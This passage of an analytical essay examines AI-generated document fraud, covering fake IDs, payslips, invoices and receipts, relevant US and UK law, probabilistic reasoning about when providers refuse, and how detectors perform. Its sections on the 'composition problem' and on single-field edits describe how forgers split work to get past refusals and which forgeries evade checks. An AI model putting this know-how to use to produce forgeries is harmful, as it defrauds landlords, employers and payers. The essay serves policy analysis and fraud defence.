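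These results are compatible with Vinogradov's. A person who knows how documents are made and has a sharp image can see defects that software misses in a phone photo. The forgeries also differed, because Das and colleagues built theirs from existing layouts and printed them on real plastic.

Garbled text is also becoming less useful as a clue, at least in English. Das and colleagues found that in 200 attempts to insert text into identity documents, a model formed the characters correctly in 98% of English fields, but in only 12% of Chinese fields and 6% of Bengali ones. An examiner who relies on garbled text will therefore catch fewer forgeries of an English-language licence than of a Bengali one.

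### Forgeries that only have to convince a person

A forgery that would fail a forensic test can still work, because the victim may not test it. Vinogradov notes that people see faces all day and can sense when one looks wrong, but few have studied a document closely. Most people couldn't describe the background pattern on their own passport.

In August 2026, IPJ Alba, the police inspectorate for Alba county, Romania, described a fraud against a 36-year-old woman in the town of Cugir (*Comunicat de presă*, 2026). People claiming to be from the National Bank of Romania and the police phoned her and, to gain her trust, sent her photos of official credentials and other documents created with AI. She transferred 68,989 lei from her savings. She soon realised she had been defrauded, and the police blocked the transfer and returned all the money.

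The police did not publish a forensic assessment of the documents, so we don't know how good they were. They convinced someone who was looking at pictures during an alarming phone call and probably had no genuine credential to compare them with. The callers were still at large when HotNews.ro reported the case in *Cum a fost păcălită o femeie, cu AI* (2026), and it was not clear which AI tool they had used.

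In a second case in the same county, a supposed central bank inspector sent a 52-year-old woman a photo of his badge through a messaging app. She told Știrile ProTV, in *Femeie din Alba, păcălită cu o legitimație falsă de inspector BNR*, that the badge had a QR code, the bank's logo and a job title, and that it was hard to believe it wasn't real. A QR code looks like a security feature, but it proves nothing unless someone checks where it leads. She sent 28,000 lei, and two days later the caller persuaded her to borrow another 40,000 lei and pay it into a cryptocurrency machine. Police recovered only the 40,000 lei.

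The effect of the images is harder to judge. The OECD's incident monitor, in *AI-Generated Fake Documents Used in Fraud Scheme in Romania*, calls the documents "instrumental" in the Cugir case, but an AI system wrote that assessment, and the police account doesn't separate the effect of the documents from that of the calls. DCNews, in *Atenție la escroci! O femeie a pierdut aproape 69.000 de lei*, describes a very similar fraud in Harghita county, where a fake police officer and a fake central bank employee persuaded a woman to hand over 40,000 lei. The report mentions no forged credentials. If a phone script can work without a fake badge, refusing to generate one may prevent only a small share of the harm, even though the badge is easy to identify.

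The police at IPJ Alba told people that officials never phone to ask for a bank transfer. This advice works however good the forgery is, because it gives the victim a reason to hang up without judging the document.

### How the law treats the document itself

Identity documents, like banknotes, are an exception to the law's usual focus on intent. Statutes in both the United States and the United Kingdom include some identity document offences that require no intent to defraud.

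The main American provision, *Fraud and related activity in connection with identification documents* (18 U.S.C. § 1028), makes it an offence to produce a false identification document "knowingly and without lawful authority". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sets out the same requirements for juries in *15.1 Fraud in Connection with Identification Documents*. Prosecutors must also prove a federal connection, for example that the document appears to come from the US government or that its production affects trade between states. They don't have to prove that the maker meant to cheat anyone.

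The statute defines a false identification document as one of a kind that people commonly accept as identification and that appears to come from a government, although no government issued it. A genuine document also counts if someone has altered it "for purposes of deceit". For a document that is fake from the start, the definition mentions only appearance and origin, both of which an AI provider can observe.

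The UK's *Identity Documents Act 2010* deals with possession of identity documents, including passports, driving licences and immigration documents. It creates a serious offence with a maximum sentence of ten years and a lesser one with a maximum of two.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove about the person's state of mind |
|---|---|
| US: producing a false identification document | That they knowingly produced it. No intent to defraud is required |
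| US: transferring one | That they knew it was stolen or that someone had produced it without lawful authority |
| US: possessing five or more | That they intended to use or transfer them unlawfully |
| US: possessing one | That they intended someone to use it to defraud the United States |
| UK: possessing one "with improper intention" | That they knew or believed it was false, and intended that they or someone else would use it to establish or verify personal information |
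| UK: possessing one "without reasonable excuse" | No particular intention |

Both laws also cover equipment for making false documents. Except for the UK's lesser offence, these equipment offences require an intention about how someone will use it.

Under the British Act, someone has an "improper intention" if they intend to use the document to prove something about a person, such as their age. They don't have to intend to gain money or cause a loss, so the 17-year-old at the bar could commit the more serious offence without committing fraud. The same offence covers a genuine document that belongs to someone else, such as an older brother's driving licence.

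The lesser offence allows for innocent uses through the words "reasonable excuse", and a props department could argue that it has one. The American production offence has no such wording, and its express exemption covers authorised law enforcement, intelligence and witness protection work. A studio that made a realistic American passport would have to argue that it had lawful authority, or that the prop did not appear to come from the government.

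American prosecutors have begun to apply these rules to image files. OnlyFake's operator, Yurii Nazarenko, pleaded guilty in February 2026 to conspiring to commit fraud in connection with identification documents. The U.S. Attorney's Office says customers used the site to generate more than 10,000 pictures of documents. The site offered passports from about 56 countries besides the United States, and customers could choose an image that looked like a scan or a photo of a document lying on a table. The office described the charges as among the first for purely digital fake documents. Because Nazarenko pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whether an image file counts as an identification document.

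The laws don't cover every official-looking credential that might persuade a victim. A police badge or a central bank inspector's pass is not on the British list. The American definition extends to foreign governments and could cover such a badge if people commonly accept it as identification, but it wouldn't cover the staff card of a private bank.

### Why a deepfake selfie reveals less

KYC material also includes images of faces, which are much harder to identify as fraud material from their content. A deepfake selfie has no crest or issuing authority, and it is an ordinary portrait until someone submits it to an identity check. People often generate realistic faces for legitimate uses such as advertisements, games and profile pictures.

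The picture is deceptive only in the identity check, where the applicant presents it as a live camera image of themselves. The deception depends on the setting, because the same file could appear on a website for a fictional dentist without misleading anyone about who had opened a bank account.

Suppose, to invent a figure, that one in every 1,000 requests for a realistic portrait was meant for identity fraud. A provider that refused them all would reject 999 legitimate requests for each fraudulent one, the same ratio as in the earlier example of ordinary letters. A provider could therefore sensibly refuse to generate passports but still generate realistic portraits.

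Material showing a synthetic person is more revealing if the person holds an identity card next to their face, or looks into the camera and turns their head as if following instructions, because this resembles what a KYC check requires and few other pictures look like it. A neutral expression and a plain background reveal much less, because genuine passport photos need them too.

Sometimes the request reveals more than the result. Das and colleagues describe face morphing, which blends two people's portraits so that face-matching software may accept either of them as the person shown. The finished picture can look like an ordinary photo of one person, and it is all the bank sees. The provider also sees the user upload two faces and ask for a passport-style blend, though the user may just be curious about what a future child would look like.

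The law also treats faces differently from documents. A portrait isn't on the British list of identity documents. The nearest American offence is using another person's "means of identification", which the U.S. Code defines to include unique biometric data. The user must intend to commit or assist another crime, or the use must be connected with one. This offence might cover a deepfake of a real customer, but it may not cover a wholly synthetic face, which belongs to nobody. In England, prosecutors could charge a person who submits a synthetic selfie with fraud by false representation, but they would have to prove dishonesty and the required intent.

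## Blank templates and filled-in documents

An identity check needs a name and a face, so a forged passport is usually complete before anyone tries to use it. People also ask for payslips, doctor's notes and bank statements as templates, which are layouts without the details of a person or transaction. A blank template contains no claim about anyone, so it can't deceive a lender or an employer until someone adds a name, a date or an amount, and each addition changes what a reviewer can infer.

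### One payslip in five versions

Landlords and lenders often ask for payslips as proof of income. The simplest request is for a generic blank payslip, with spaces for the employer, the employee, gross pay, deductions and net pay. New employers, bookkeepers, payroll teachers and people who write accounting software all ask for these. A fraudster could use the same layout, but the request gives a reviewer almost no evidence of fraud.

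A blank might instead copy the payslip of a real supermarket chain, down to the typeface and the order of the columns. The chain's payroll department, a lender that trains staff to spot forgeries, or a developer whose software reads payslips might ask for it. Most honest people who want a generic blank have no use for this one; a small employer's staff, for example, don't work for the supermarket. The user also may not have permission to use the chain's branding.

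A third user wants a generic payslip filled in for Priya Nolan of Harrow & Finch Joinery, both invented. Textbook writers, software testers and film crews need completed examples, and fictional names let them avoid exposing anyone's salary. The names suggest that the user wants an example but don't prove it, because a fraudster can also invent an employer and pose as that employer when a landlord calls for a reference.

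If Priya Nolan appears on the supermarket's payslip instead, the honest users are mainly the supermarket's own trainers and perhaps a film crew that wants a familiar employer. But the payslip also suits someone renting a flat under a false name, who needs proof of pay in that name from a company the landlord has heard of. A reviewer who knew that Priya Nolan didn't exist would also know that the supermarket had never paid her.

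The fifth version has the supermarket's design and the name, staff number and tax code of a real employee. For a payroll office, this is the most ordinary of the versions, but the office has software that prints payslips from its records, so it has little reason to ask a chatbot for one. An employee might want to replace a lost payslip with a copy showing the same figures, which would still be a false document because the employer didn't make it. Another employee might want a payslip that overstates their salary by a few hundred pounds, and an identity thief might want one in a victim's name. The real details show that the user knows a good deal about this employee, but that is true of the employee, the payroll office and the thief.

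### Why extra detail can lower suspicion

An added detail raises the probability of fraud only if it rules out a larger share of honest users than of fraudsters. Suppose 400 people ask for a blank copy of a real employer's payslip, and 60 of them (15%) plan a fraud, while another 3,000 ask for a completed payslip with fictional names, and 30 of them (1%) plan a fraud. The completed payslip contains more detail but is much less suspicious, because fictional names are useful to teachers and mostly useless to fraudsters.

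Real names are a poor warning sign of fraud because people usually fill in forms about themselves. An honest job application contains a true name, address and date of birth. The sole director of a small company may also issue payslips to herself, so the employer, the employee and the person requesting the document are in effect the same. A filter that blocked real names would stop her but let through a fraudster's alias.

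In sick notes, the apparent author can matter more than the amount of detail. In Britain, employees who have been ill for a week or less can generally certify the illness themselves, so a self-certificate with the employee's name, symptoms and dates is legitimate. A patient's request for the same details above a doctor's signature is suspicious, since patients don't write doctors' notes.

Reviewers also can't reliably tell which names are invented. There may be a real Harrow & Finch Joinery, and there are real people called John Smith. A model that makes up an employee for a sample payslip may accidentally use a living person's name, and a fraudster can claim that a real victim is fictional. Reviewers can easily check whether a supermarket chain exists, but small firms and private individuals are much harder to check.

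### Editing an existing document

A payslip fraud can start from a genuine payslip instead of a template. An employee can take a payslip for £2,150 and change the first digit to a 3. The employer, tax code and layout are all real, and only that digit is false. A lender who checks whether the document looks like one of the employer's payslips will conclude that it does, because nearly all of it is genuine.

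Changing one figure on a payslip can make it contradict others. Net pay should equal gross pay minus deductions, and many payslips also show running totals for the tax year, so a careful forger has to alter several figures consistently. A doctor's note has no figures that must add up, so a patient can change "unfit for work until 7 March" to "17 March" without altering anything else.

As with an edited passport, the AI provider sees what has changed and the recipient doesn't. A request to raise the salary on a pay stub and make the totals agree is hard to explain innocently, but a payroll clerk correcting a mistake before payday might use the same words. The difference is whether the user is changing their own draft or a record someone else has already issued, and the provider often can't tell which.

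How much of a document the model creates is therefore a bad basis for a rule. Replacing one digit on a real payslip may be a crime, even though designing an entire fictional one is usually harmless. Legislators have generally treated alteration like creation. In the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2017), to "produce" an identification document includes altering it. Under the UK's *Identity Documents Act 2010*, making a false identity document includes modifying a document so that it becomes false. Das and colleagues distinguish editing single fields from synthesizing full documents, but say that generative AI lets people with minimal technical expertise do both.

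### The composition problem

Suppose a provider's AI system supplies blank payslips but refuses to fill them in with a real employer and employee. A fraudster can type those details into the blank form with a word processor. The form is harmless and the typing is ordinary word processing, so only the fraudster knows that the two steps together produce a forged payslip. This is the composition problem, and it means a rule against filled-in documents may only move the last step to another program.

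Forgers divided the work in this way long before generative AI. According to the federal appeal decision *United States v. Vladimir Cabrera* (First Circuit, 2000), Cabrera scanned genuine driving licences, birth certificates and other official documents in 1998, and kept copies without the identifying details as templates. His accomplice added new details to the printed documents, trimmed them and laminated them where necessary. Cabrera used an ordinary commercial photo program.

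Any number of people can also reuse a template once someone has made it. *Phony Identification and Credentials via the Internet* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes about 60 websites that offered false identification or the means to make it. Customers who downloaded a template added a photo and signature, typed in a name and address, then printed and laminated the result. Refusing to make a template therefore prevents little if a good copy is already online.

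Sometimes a government unknowingly issues a genuine document with false information on it. Thomas Seitz, a convicted fraudster who testified to the Subcommittee, got a state identity card this way, using a false birth certificate.

#### The work that remains

A provider that refuses to fill in the payslip can reply that finishing a forgery takes work. The forger needs a plausible staff number, deductions that match the salary, and text that matches the rest of the page. If the landlord wants a photo of the paper copy, the forger also has to make the file look like creased paper on a table. An image model might do all of this in one request, and without it some people would give up or make mistakes.

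Prices collected by the Subcommittee suggest that buyers would pay for this work, at least for plastic cards. One website charged $12.95 a month for access to templates that included 13 states' driving licences. Another charged $100 for a single finished card that closely resembled an Oklahoma licence. Law enforcement estimated that the second site took about $1 million from 21,000 orders in roughly three months, while billing records for the first show 621 orders over two months. These figures cover different periods, and those for the second site are estimates. Buyers of finished cards were also paying for printing and lamination, which are unnecessary when a landlord accepts a PDF.

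The reply is weakest when the recipient barely looks at the document. The Subcommittee also describes tests by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, whose investigators made fake police credentials with graphics software and pictures from websites. The credentials looked little like real ones, but the investigators used them to get past security at 21 sensitive sites, including the CIA and the FBI. Finishing a template is also a small obstacle for employees who inflate their own salaries, because they have a genuine payslip to copy, but a larger one for an outsider who has to guess the details and satisfy someone who will check them. Making many documents adds less work than it seems, since mail-merge software can fill in 500 payslips from a spreadsheet.

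Under the refusal formula, the decision depends heavily on how difficult the last step is. Suppose again that a fraud does 100 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, and that 20% of requests for a filled-in payslip from a real employer are fraudulent. If the fraudster can do the typing in two minutes, refusing may prevent only 1% of the harm. The threshold for refusing is then 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, so the provider should fill in the payslip. If refusing prevents half the harm because many fraudsters can't finish the job, the threshold is 1/(1 + 50), or about 2%, and the provider should refuse. The provider breaks even when refusing prevents 4% of the harm.

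A provider could instead refuse earlier, when the user asks for a blank copy of the supermarket's payslip. This would affect far fewer honest users than a ban on all blank payslips. But a fraudster can paste the supermarket's logo onto a generic blank, and a provider can't sensibly refuse to draw a table with a column for deductions.

### How the law treats unfinished articles

Legislators have faced the same problem, and they mostly deal with it by asking what the person with the template knew or intended. The main American and British offences are below.

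| Offence | What it covers | Required state of mind | Usual maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: producing, transferring or possessing a "document-making implement" | Templates, files and equipment specifically configured or primarily used for making identity documents | Intent that someone will use it to make a false identity document or another such implement | 15 years |
| UK: possessing an article for use in fraud | Any article, including electronic data | Intent that someone will use it in a fraud | 5 years |
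| UK: making, adapting or supplying such an article | Any article, including electronic data | Knowledge that its design is for fraud, or intent that someone will use it for fraud | 10 years |
| UK: making or possessing identity forgery equipment with intent | Equipment and materials specially designed or adapted for false identity documents | Knowledge of that design, and intent that someone will make and use a false document | 10 years |
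| UK: possessing the same equipment without reasonable excuse | The same equipment and materials | Knowledge of that design | 2 years |

*Public Law 106–578* (2000) added the words "template, computer file, computer disc" to the American definition. The First Circuit had decided Cabrera's appeal a few months earlier under the old wording, which covered implements "specially designed or primarily used" for making identity documents. Cabrera argued that computers, scanners and printers have many other uses. The court replied that his system, with its stored templates, was specially designed for forgery. It suggested that a standard computer without special hardware or software might fall outside the law, as an office photocopier would. Two of the three judges also held that "primarily used" refers to how the defendant used the equipment, not how other people use theirs.

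By that reasoning, a general-purpose image model looks more like the office photocopier than Cabrera's system, though a licence template it produced could still be an implement in its own right.

Under the U.S. Code, a person who possesses a template with the required intent normally faces up to 15 years in prison, compared with up to five for making a single false foreign passport. The statute contains no explanation for the difference, but one template can produce many forgeries.

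A blank can legally count as an identification document before anyone fills it in. The American definition of an identification document refers to its function "when completed with information concerning a particular individual", and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that courts had applied the term to blank birth certificates and driving licences. The separate definition of a false identification document doesn't contain those words, so it is less clear whether a home-made blank qualifies as one.

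None of this American law applies to the supermarket payslip or to a blank bank statement, because neither appears to come from a government. The Ninth Circuit's *Fraud in Connection with Identification Documents*, a model jury instruction, notes that private financial institutions are not an "issuing authority". Prosecutors would have to rely on other laws.

The UK's Fraud Act 2006 is much broader and can cover a template for a payslip or a doctor's note. It also applies to files on a home computer, whereas the older offence of "going equipped" to cheat applied only when the person was away from home. Fraud has to involve money or other property, so a doctor's note template could qualify if someone meant to use it to claim sick pay, but probably not if a student only meant to postpone an exam with it.

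Prosecutors can prove that someone knew what an article was designed for more easily with some articles than with others. The Home Office gives the example of a device that makes an electricity meter malfunction so that the supplier undercharges. Anyone who understands the device can see its purpose, but a blank payslip doesn't make its purpose clear. Prosecutors then need other evidence, which sellers sometimes provide in their advertising. The Subcommittee found websites that described their products as novelties while hinting that they were good enough to be illegal, including one that urged customers to order "before we are shut down by the authorities".

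The law on printing equipment relies most heavily on what the supplier knows. The Home Office's notes to the *Specialist Printing Equipment and Materials (Offences) Act 2015* (2015) explain that specialist equipment includes anything "capable of being used" to make identity documents, bank cards and certain other items. Read literally, that covers many office printers. A supplier commits the offence only if they know that someone will use the equipment, or intends to use it, for a crime. London's Metropolitan Police had already agreed a voluntary code of conduct with suppliers. Suppliers can learn something about a customer, even though they can't tell from the printer what the customer will print.

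### Official specimens

Governments publish pictures of identity documents so that people who check them know what genuine ones look like. The Council of the European Union's *Public register of authentic identity and travel documents online (PRADO)* (2015) advertises easy access to images and technical descriptions of the most commonly used documents. The Slovenian Police say the register is for the general public and organisations such as employers, post offices, banks and vehicle rental agencies.

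The register doesn't contain everything a forger would want to know. The Council of the European Union's *About PRADO* explains that experts in the participating countries select the information from a classified system, and that the public descriptions cover some of the most important security features. A provider that refuses to describe the layout of a common passport is therefore withholding something anyone can look up, while one that puts a user's chosen name and photo on the passport supplies something the register does not.

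Like the supermarket payslip for Priya Nolan, a specimen driving licence typically combines a real issuer with an invented holder. It is innocent because the issuer made it and usually marks it as a specimen. The mark offers protection only while it stays on the document, and American experience with disclaimers shows how easily this can fail.

From 1982, federal law required businesses that sent out unofficial identity cards showing an age or birth date to print "NOT A GOVERNMENT DOCUMENT" on both sides. The Subcommittee found no prosecutions under this rule. When its investigators bought a fake Oklahoma card, the words were on the plastic pouch it came in, according to HeraldNet's *U.S. is cracking down on sites that sell fake IDs*. Congress repealed the rule in 2000. According to a statement in the Congressional Record (2000), manufacturers had used the disclaimers to escape liability,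 although customers could easily remove them.

An AI image editor may be able to remove a specimen mark just as easily, but the user has to ask for it, and the request is evidence of what the user wants. Someone who wants to see a specimen licence may work at a car rental desk, but a user who uploads one and asks the model to erase the mark, replace the portrait and change the name is asking for a completed false licence. The provider should judge that request by the licence it would produce, even if the uploaded image is innocent.

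## Invoices, receipts and notices that carry real branding

Only a government can legitimately issue a driving licence, but many people have legitimate reasons to ask an image model for a courier company's invoice. An accounts clerk at the company might want one to bill a customer for £4,800. The company's design agency might want the same page to see how a new logo looks above a column of figures. A fraudster might want it to collect £4,800 from someone who owes the courier money. The model could produce the same file for all three.

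The logo is therefore evidence of fraud only if the person asking has no authority to use the brand, and the image alone can't show whether they do. This hardly matters with a passport, because almost nobody who asks a chatbot for one has the state's authority to issue it.

Authority to handle a company's invoices also has limits. The design agency is allowed to lay out the invoice but has no right to send it to a customer, and the clerk who bills customers may not be allowed to change the account customers pay into. Companies also delegate billing to outside bookkeepers and franchisees, whose names may not appear on the invoice.

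### Two requests for the same invoice

In the invented population used earlier, 5% of requests for branded invoices were fraudulent, which is odds of 1 to 19. That figure averages over requesters with very different connections to the brand, so evidence about a particular requester's connection can change the odds substantially.

Suppose that 40% of the honest requests come through an AI deployment run by the company named on the invoice, compared with 2% of the fraudulent ones. A request through such a deployment then has a likelihood ratio of 2/40, or 0.05. Suppose also that 30% of fraudulent requests ask the AI system to replace the bank details on another firm's invoice, but only 3% of honest ones do. That feature has a ratio of 10. Multiplying the odds by these ratios gives:

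| What the provider knows | Likelihood ratio | Odds of fraud | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the invoice carries real branding | – | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| The request comes through the company's own deployment | 0.05 | 1 to 380 | about 0.3% |
| The user wants to replace the bank details on another firm's invoice | 10 | 10 to 19 | about 34% |

At 5%, small changes in the share of harm that refusing prevents changed the decision. If a fraud again does 100 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, the provider should now answer the first request even if refusing would prevent the whole fraud. It should refuse the second if refusing would prevent at least 2% of the harm.

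When both facts are known about a request, multiplying their ratios gives a probability of 2.6%, but this is correct only if the facts are independent among fraudsters and among honest users. Here they probably aren't. Honest staff would rarely use their own company's system to edit another firm's invoice, while a dishonest employee might use it mostly for that. If half of the fraudulent requests in company deployments were for new bank details, compared with 1% of the honest ones, the probability would be about 12%, high enough to refuse under either of the earlier thresholds.

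Trusting requests from company deployments more also raises the estimated probability of fraud for all other requests. Of the 20,000 invoice requests, 980 fraudulent ones and 11,400 honest ones would come from outside those deployments, a fraud rate of 7.9%. A provider with a threshold of 4.8% would refuse all 11,400 honest requests, even though nothing about the people making them has changed.

### What an AI system can learn about the requester

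The easiest evidence to get is the user's own account of their role. Anyone can type "I work in the courier's billing team", and a fraudster has more reason to volunteer it than a clerk who doesn't expect anyone to ask. If fraudsters and clerks say it equally often, its likelihood ratio is 1, so it doesn't help tell them apart. A detailed account is slightly stronger evidence because the user can contradict it later, for example by not knowing what the company charges for.

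An operator's instructions are usually better evidence. An operator is a business that builds a product on someone else's AI model and writes the standing instructions for it. If the courier's instructions describe an assistant for its billing staff, an outsider would need a staff login to use it. But anyone who rents access to the model can write instructions in the courier's name. The provider can check that name against the operator's contract or payment records, which the model may never see. Many small firms have no such assistant and use an ordinary consumer account.

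Account type matters mainly when a verified company name matches the brand in the request. A joinery firm's business account shows that somebody pays for a subscription, but it doesn't entitle the firm to issue a courier's invoices. Even a matching account does little to rule out fraud by an employee or by someone who has taken over an employee's login.

An uploaded original proves less than it seems to, because every customer of the courier has a genuine invoice, and so does a criminal who has been reading a customer's email. The original design files or an unpublished logo would be stronger evidence, though people can steal or share those too. A new business may have nothing to upload because it has never sent an invoice.

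Earlier turns in the conversation can help show whether a user has authority to act for a business. A user who has spent an hour reconciling the courier's fuel costs probably works for it or its accountant, since few fraudsters would bother. A user who asks which firms supply a particular school and then wants an invoice from one of them can look more suspicious. But many honest users open a new chat and make one request, and a careful fraudster can do the same.

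A freelance designer might have none of the stronger evidence. She works from a personal account, has a logo from her client, and starts a new chat for each job. The provider could ask for the client's written permission, but that is as easy to forge as an invoice. It could instead supply the layout with dummy bank details, which are enough for design work but not for redirecting a payment. This would cause her little inconvenience, although a fraudster could still type in real details afterwards.

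Genuine authority doesn't rule out fraud either. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of fraud by people against their own employers. Accounting staff committed 13% of them, as many as any other department. ASIS's *Fraud Prevention Background Checks* explains that accounting and operations staff have broad access to assets and financial records. Billing schemes, in which an employee gets the employer to pay false or inflated invoices, made up 21% of the cases, with a median loss of $90,000. The examiners chose which cases to submit, so these figures don't measure how common fraud is among accountants, but they show why the first request in the table still has some probability of fraud.

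### Invoices and notices that misdirect payments

A false invoice usually works by diverting a payment to the wrong account. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, describes invoice and mandate scams in which the victim is trying to pay a legitimate supplier, builder or solicitor, and a criminal persuades them to send the money to another account. It says this often involves intercepting emails or breaking into an email account. The invoice can carry a genuine logo and request money the victim really owes for real work, so the account number may be the only false detail.

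American figures use a broader category, business email compromise, in which criminals take over or imitate a business email account, often to get a payment sent to them. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the 2025 totals, counted from complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report*, a note from the law firm Adams and Reese, compares those totals with 2024.

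| Type of fraud | Cases or complaints, 2024 | Cases or complaints, 2025 | Losses, 2024 | Losses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: invoice and mandate scams | 2,361 | 2,305 | £43.1m | £41.3m |
| UK: impersonation of a chief executive or other senior official | 277 | 197 | £11.9m | £5.6m |
| UK: impersonation of other organisations, such as utilities and government departments | 19,770 | 18,435 | £37.2m | £36.9m |
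| US: business email compromise | 21,442 | 24,768 | $2.77bn | $3.05bn |

British invoice scams were at their lowest recorded level in 2025, with half as many cases as in 2020. These figures show no sign that better image generators have caused a wave of invoice fraud in Britain. American losses rose by about 10%, but the FBI's category includes frauds with no invoice, and neither source counts the forged invoices criminals used.

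AI may be more common in these frauds than victims realise. Only 135 of the American business email complaints mentioned AI, about 0.5% of the total. They reported losses of $30.3 million, about 1% of all losses from these complaints. A company that has paid the wrong account usually can't tell what software the criminal used. The FBI similarly thinks many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI was involved.

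The average British invoice scam cost about £18,000, and victims got back 48% of the total. That average covers only frauds that succeeded, so using it as the expected harm in the refusal formula would overstate the harm per attempt. Nobody appears to have published the success rate, but if one attempt in 100 worked, the expected loss per attempt would be about £180 before any money was recovered.

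Comparing the account number with the one on earlier invoices, or phoning the supplier on a number the customer already had, is a better check than judging the page by its appearance. Either check works on a perfect forgery and on a genuine invoice with a single altered field. UK Finance says that fraudulent payments are harder to spot at businesses, which suffered 68% of the losses, because businesses regularly make large genuine payments.

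A notice of an unpaid fine or overdue tax can also carry a real crest or logo, but the recipient may have no earlier notice to compare it with. Genuine notices usually come from a single authority with its own printing system, so a stranger's request for a completed tax demand is more like a request for a passport than a request for an invoice. In Britain, false fines and tax demands fall under the third row of the table, where the average loss was about £2,000. That row also includes phone calls and fake computer repairs, so forged notices account for only part of its total losses.

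### Receipts that support false claims

A receipt records a payment that has supposedly already happened. The person who presents it uses the shop's record to claim money from an employer, insurer or tax office, without pretending to be the shop. An expenses clerk expects an employee's receipts to carry other businesses' branding, so a supermarket's logo raises no suspicion.

An AI provider may get an honest request from a plumber or market trader for a receipt to give a customer who paid cash, but a supermarket's till prints its own receipts. When someone who doesn't work for a supermarket chain asks for one of its receipts with a particular date and total, the main innocent explanations are things like teaching and software testing.

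A claimant who spent £18 on lunch can ask an AI system to turn the receipt into one for £48, with the right address, date and menu items. Phoning the restaurant to ask whether it was open or sells those dishes would not expose the change. The bank record would show the amount paid, unless the claimant paid in cash.

Emburse, which sells expense-management software, commissioned an online survey of 1,000 American and 1,000 British workers in May 2026. Emburse's *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI to Generate Fake Expense* reports these answers from the Americans:

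- 19% had used AI to invent a purchase.
- 15% had used it to raise the price of something they had bought.
- 6% had used it to replace a lost receipt for a genuine purchase.

These add up to 40%, so roughly one in seven of those who had faked a receipt was trying to document a real expense. Such a receipt is false because the shop didn't issue it, but if the details are right, the employer pays no more than it owes. A filter can't distinguish it from a receipt for an invented purchase from the image alone. In the British half of the survey, 29% admitted using AI to generate or manipulate receipts to top up their salary, according to Emburse's *Over a Quarter of UK Employees Admit to Using AI to Generate*.

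Among the Americans who had faked receipts, 40% said they had used AI tools paid for by their employer. Account type is poor evidence in these cases because the forger works for the company, whereas an outsider who forges a courier's invoice seldom has the courier's AI account. If 40% of honest requests for receipts also came through company accounts, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and account type would not help distinguish fraudulent requests from honest ones.

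Among receipts that the expense software vendor AppZen flagged as fake, the share made with AI rose from zero in March 2025 to 70.8% by mid-May 2026, according to Business 2 Community's *AI-Generated Receipts Reshape Expense Fraud Controls*. In the data, 745 employees at 174 companies used 1,471 AI-generated receipts to claim a total of $148,143. AI overtook online templates in April 2026. Gaetano (2026), in *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars*, notes that people had previously relied on specialised templates from dubious websites.

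The 70.8% is a share of the fakes AppZen caught. It doesn't show how many expense claims were fraudulent, or whether expense fraud grew, because people may have switched from templates to AI. The AI-generated fakes were for small amounts, with a median of $32 and an average of about $101, compared with $182 for template-based fakes. Small claims are more likely to fall below the amount that requires a manager's review.

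The two vendors' figures are hard to reconcile. The 745 employees AppZen caught average about four per company. If 40% of staff had faked receipts and AppZen had caught all of them, the average company would have had only 11 employees. Companies that buy such software are presumably much larger, so either the survey greatly overstates the practice or AppZen misses most of it. Both vendors sell protection against fake receipts, and neither figure can serve as a base rate.

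### What detecting AI can and can't settle

Recipients who can no longer judge a document by eye may turn to software that looks for traces of AI generation. In August 2026, Richard Atkinson, head of fraud in Australia and New Zealand at the credit bureau Experian, said that finding false payslips and bank statements by manual review was "nearing on impossible". Tchetchenian (2026), in *Experian’s fraud chief says AI documents ‘near impossible’ to detect*, reports that the company was seeing the greatest exposure in mortgage and vehicle finance.

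The AIGDoc study, published in September 2026, tested whether existing detectors of AI-generated images work on documents. For an initial controlled comparison, the researchers collected 545 photos of documents, including receipts and tickets, and 545 ordinary photos, then used the same AI models to make a synthetic version of each. They set six detectors so that each wrongly flagged 5% of the real images.

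The detectors did worse on documents, where their average AUC was about 7 percentage points lower. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random synthetic image as more suspicious than a random real one. The detector with the highest AUC caught 73% of the synthetic photos but only 59% of the synthetic documents.

*Beyond Natural Images* attributes much of the difference to blank background. Many detectors examine only the centre of an image, which on a receipt or form may be mostly background. The traces of generation tend to collect around the edges of letters. When the researchers gave the same detector small sections of each document, it caught 45% of the synthetic sections without text and 63% of those with the most text.

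They then built the full AIGDoc collection, with about 27,000 synthetic documents from 13 generation methods. Some were new images, and others were real documents in which a model had changed an amount, date or other important field. The researchers tested nine existing detectors and trained their own. The table compares PROBE, the best of the nine, with two versions of the new one, both of which examine the part of the page with the most text. Guessing would score 50%.

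| Test | PROBE | New detector trained on ordinary photos | New detector trained on documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tests | 70.2% | 79.1% | 85.3% |
| New documents from GPT-Image-2 | 51.2% | 59.7% | 83.9% |
| Photographed documents edited with Nano-Banana-2 | 50.4% | 57.4% | 60.6% |
| Digital documents edited with Qwen-Image-Edit | 39.1% | 75.4% | 65.6% |
| Digital documents edited with Nano-Banana-2 | 36.1% | 50.1% | 50.0% |

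Training on documents helped on average, and especially with GPT-Image-2. It made no difference in the last row and reduced accuracy in the row above, possibly because the training documents were all photographs. Many companies send invoices as digital files that have never been on paper, and the detectors mostly failed the test closest to changing an account number on a PDF.

Even a perfect detector of AI-generated documents would reveal little about whether an invoice or payment email is fraudulent, because honest small firms also use AI tools for their paperwork.

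For receipts, the detector's accuracy matters much more. Suppose that 1% of the receipts an employer gets are fraudulent, and that AI made 70% of the fraudulent receipts and one in 1,000 of the honest ones. A flag from a perfect detector would raise the probability of fraud to 88%. If the detector instead classified 85% of AI-made receipts and 85% of other receipts correctly, a flag would raise the probability to only 4%, because nearly all flags would be false alarms about ordinary receipts. An employer that treated a flag as proof would accuse about 23 honest employees for each dishonest one.

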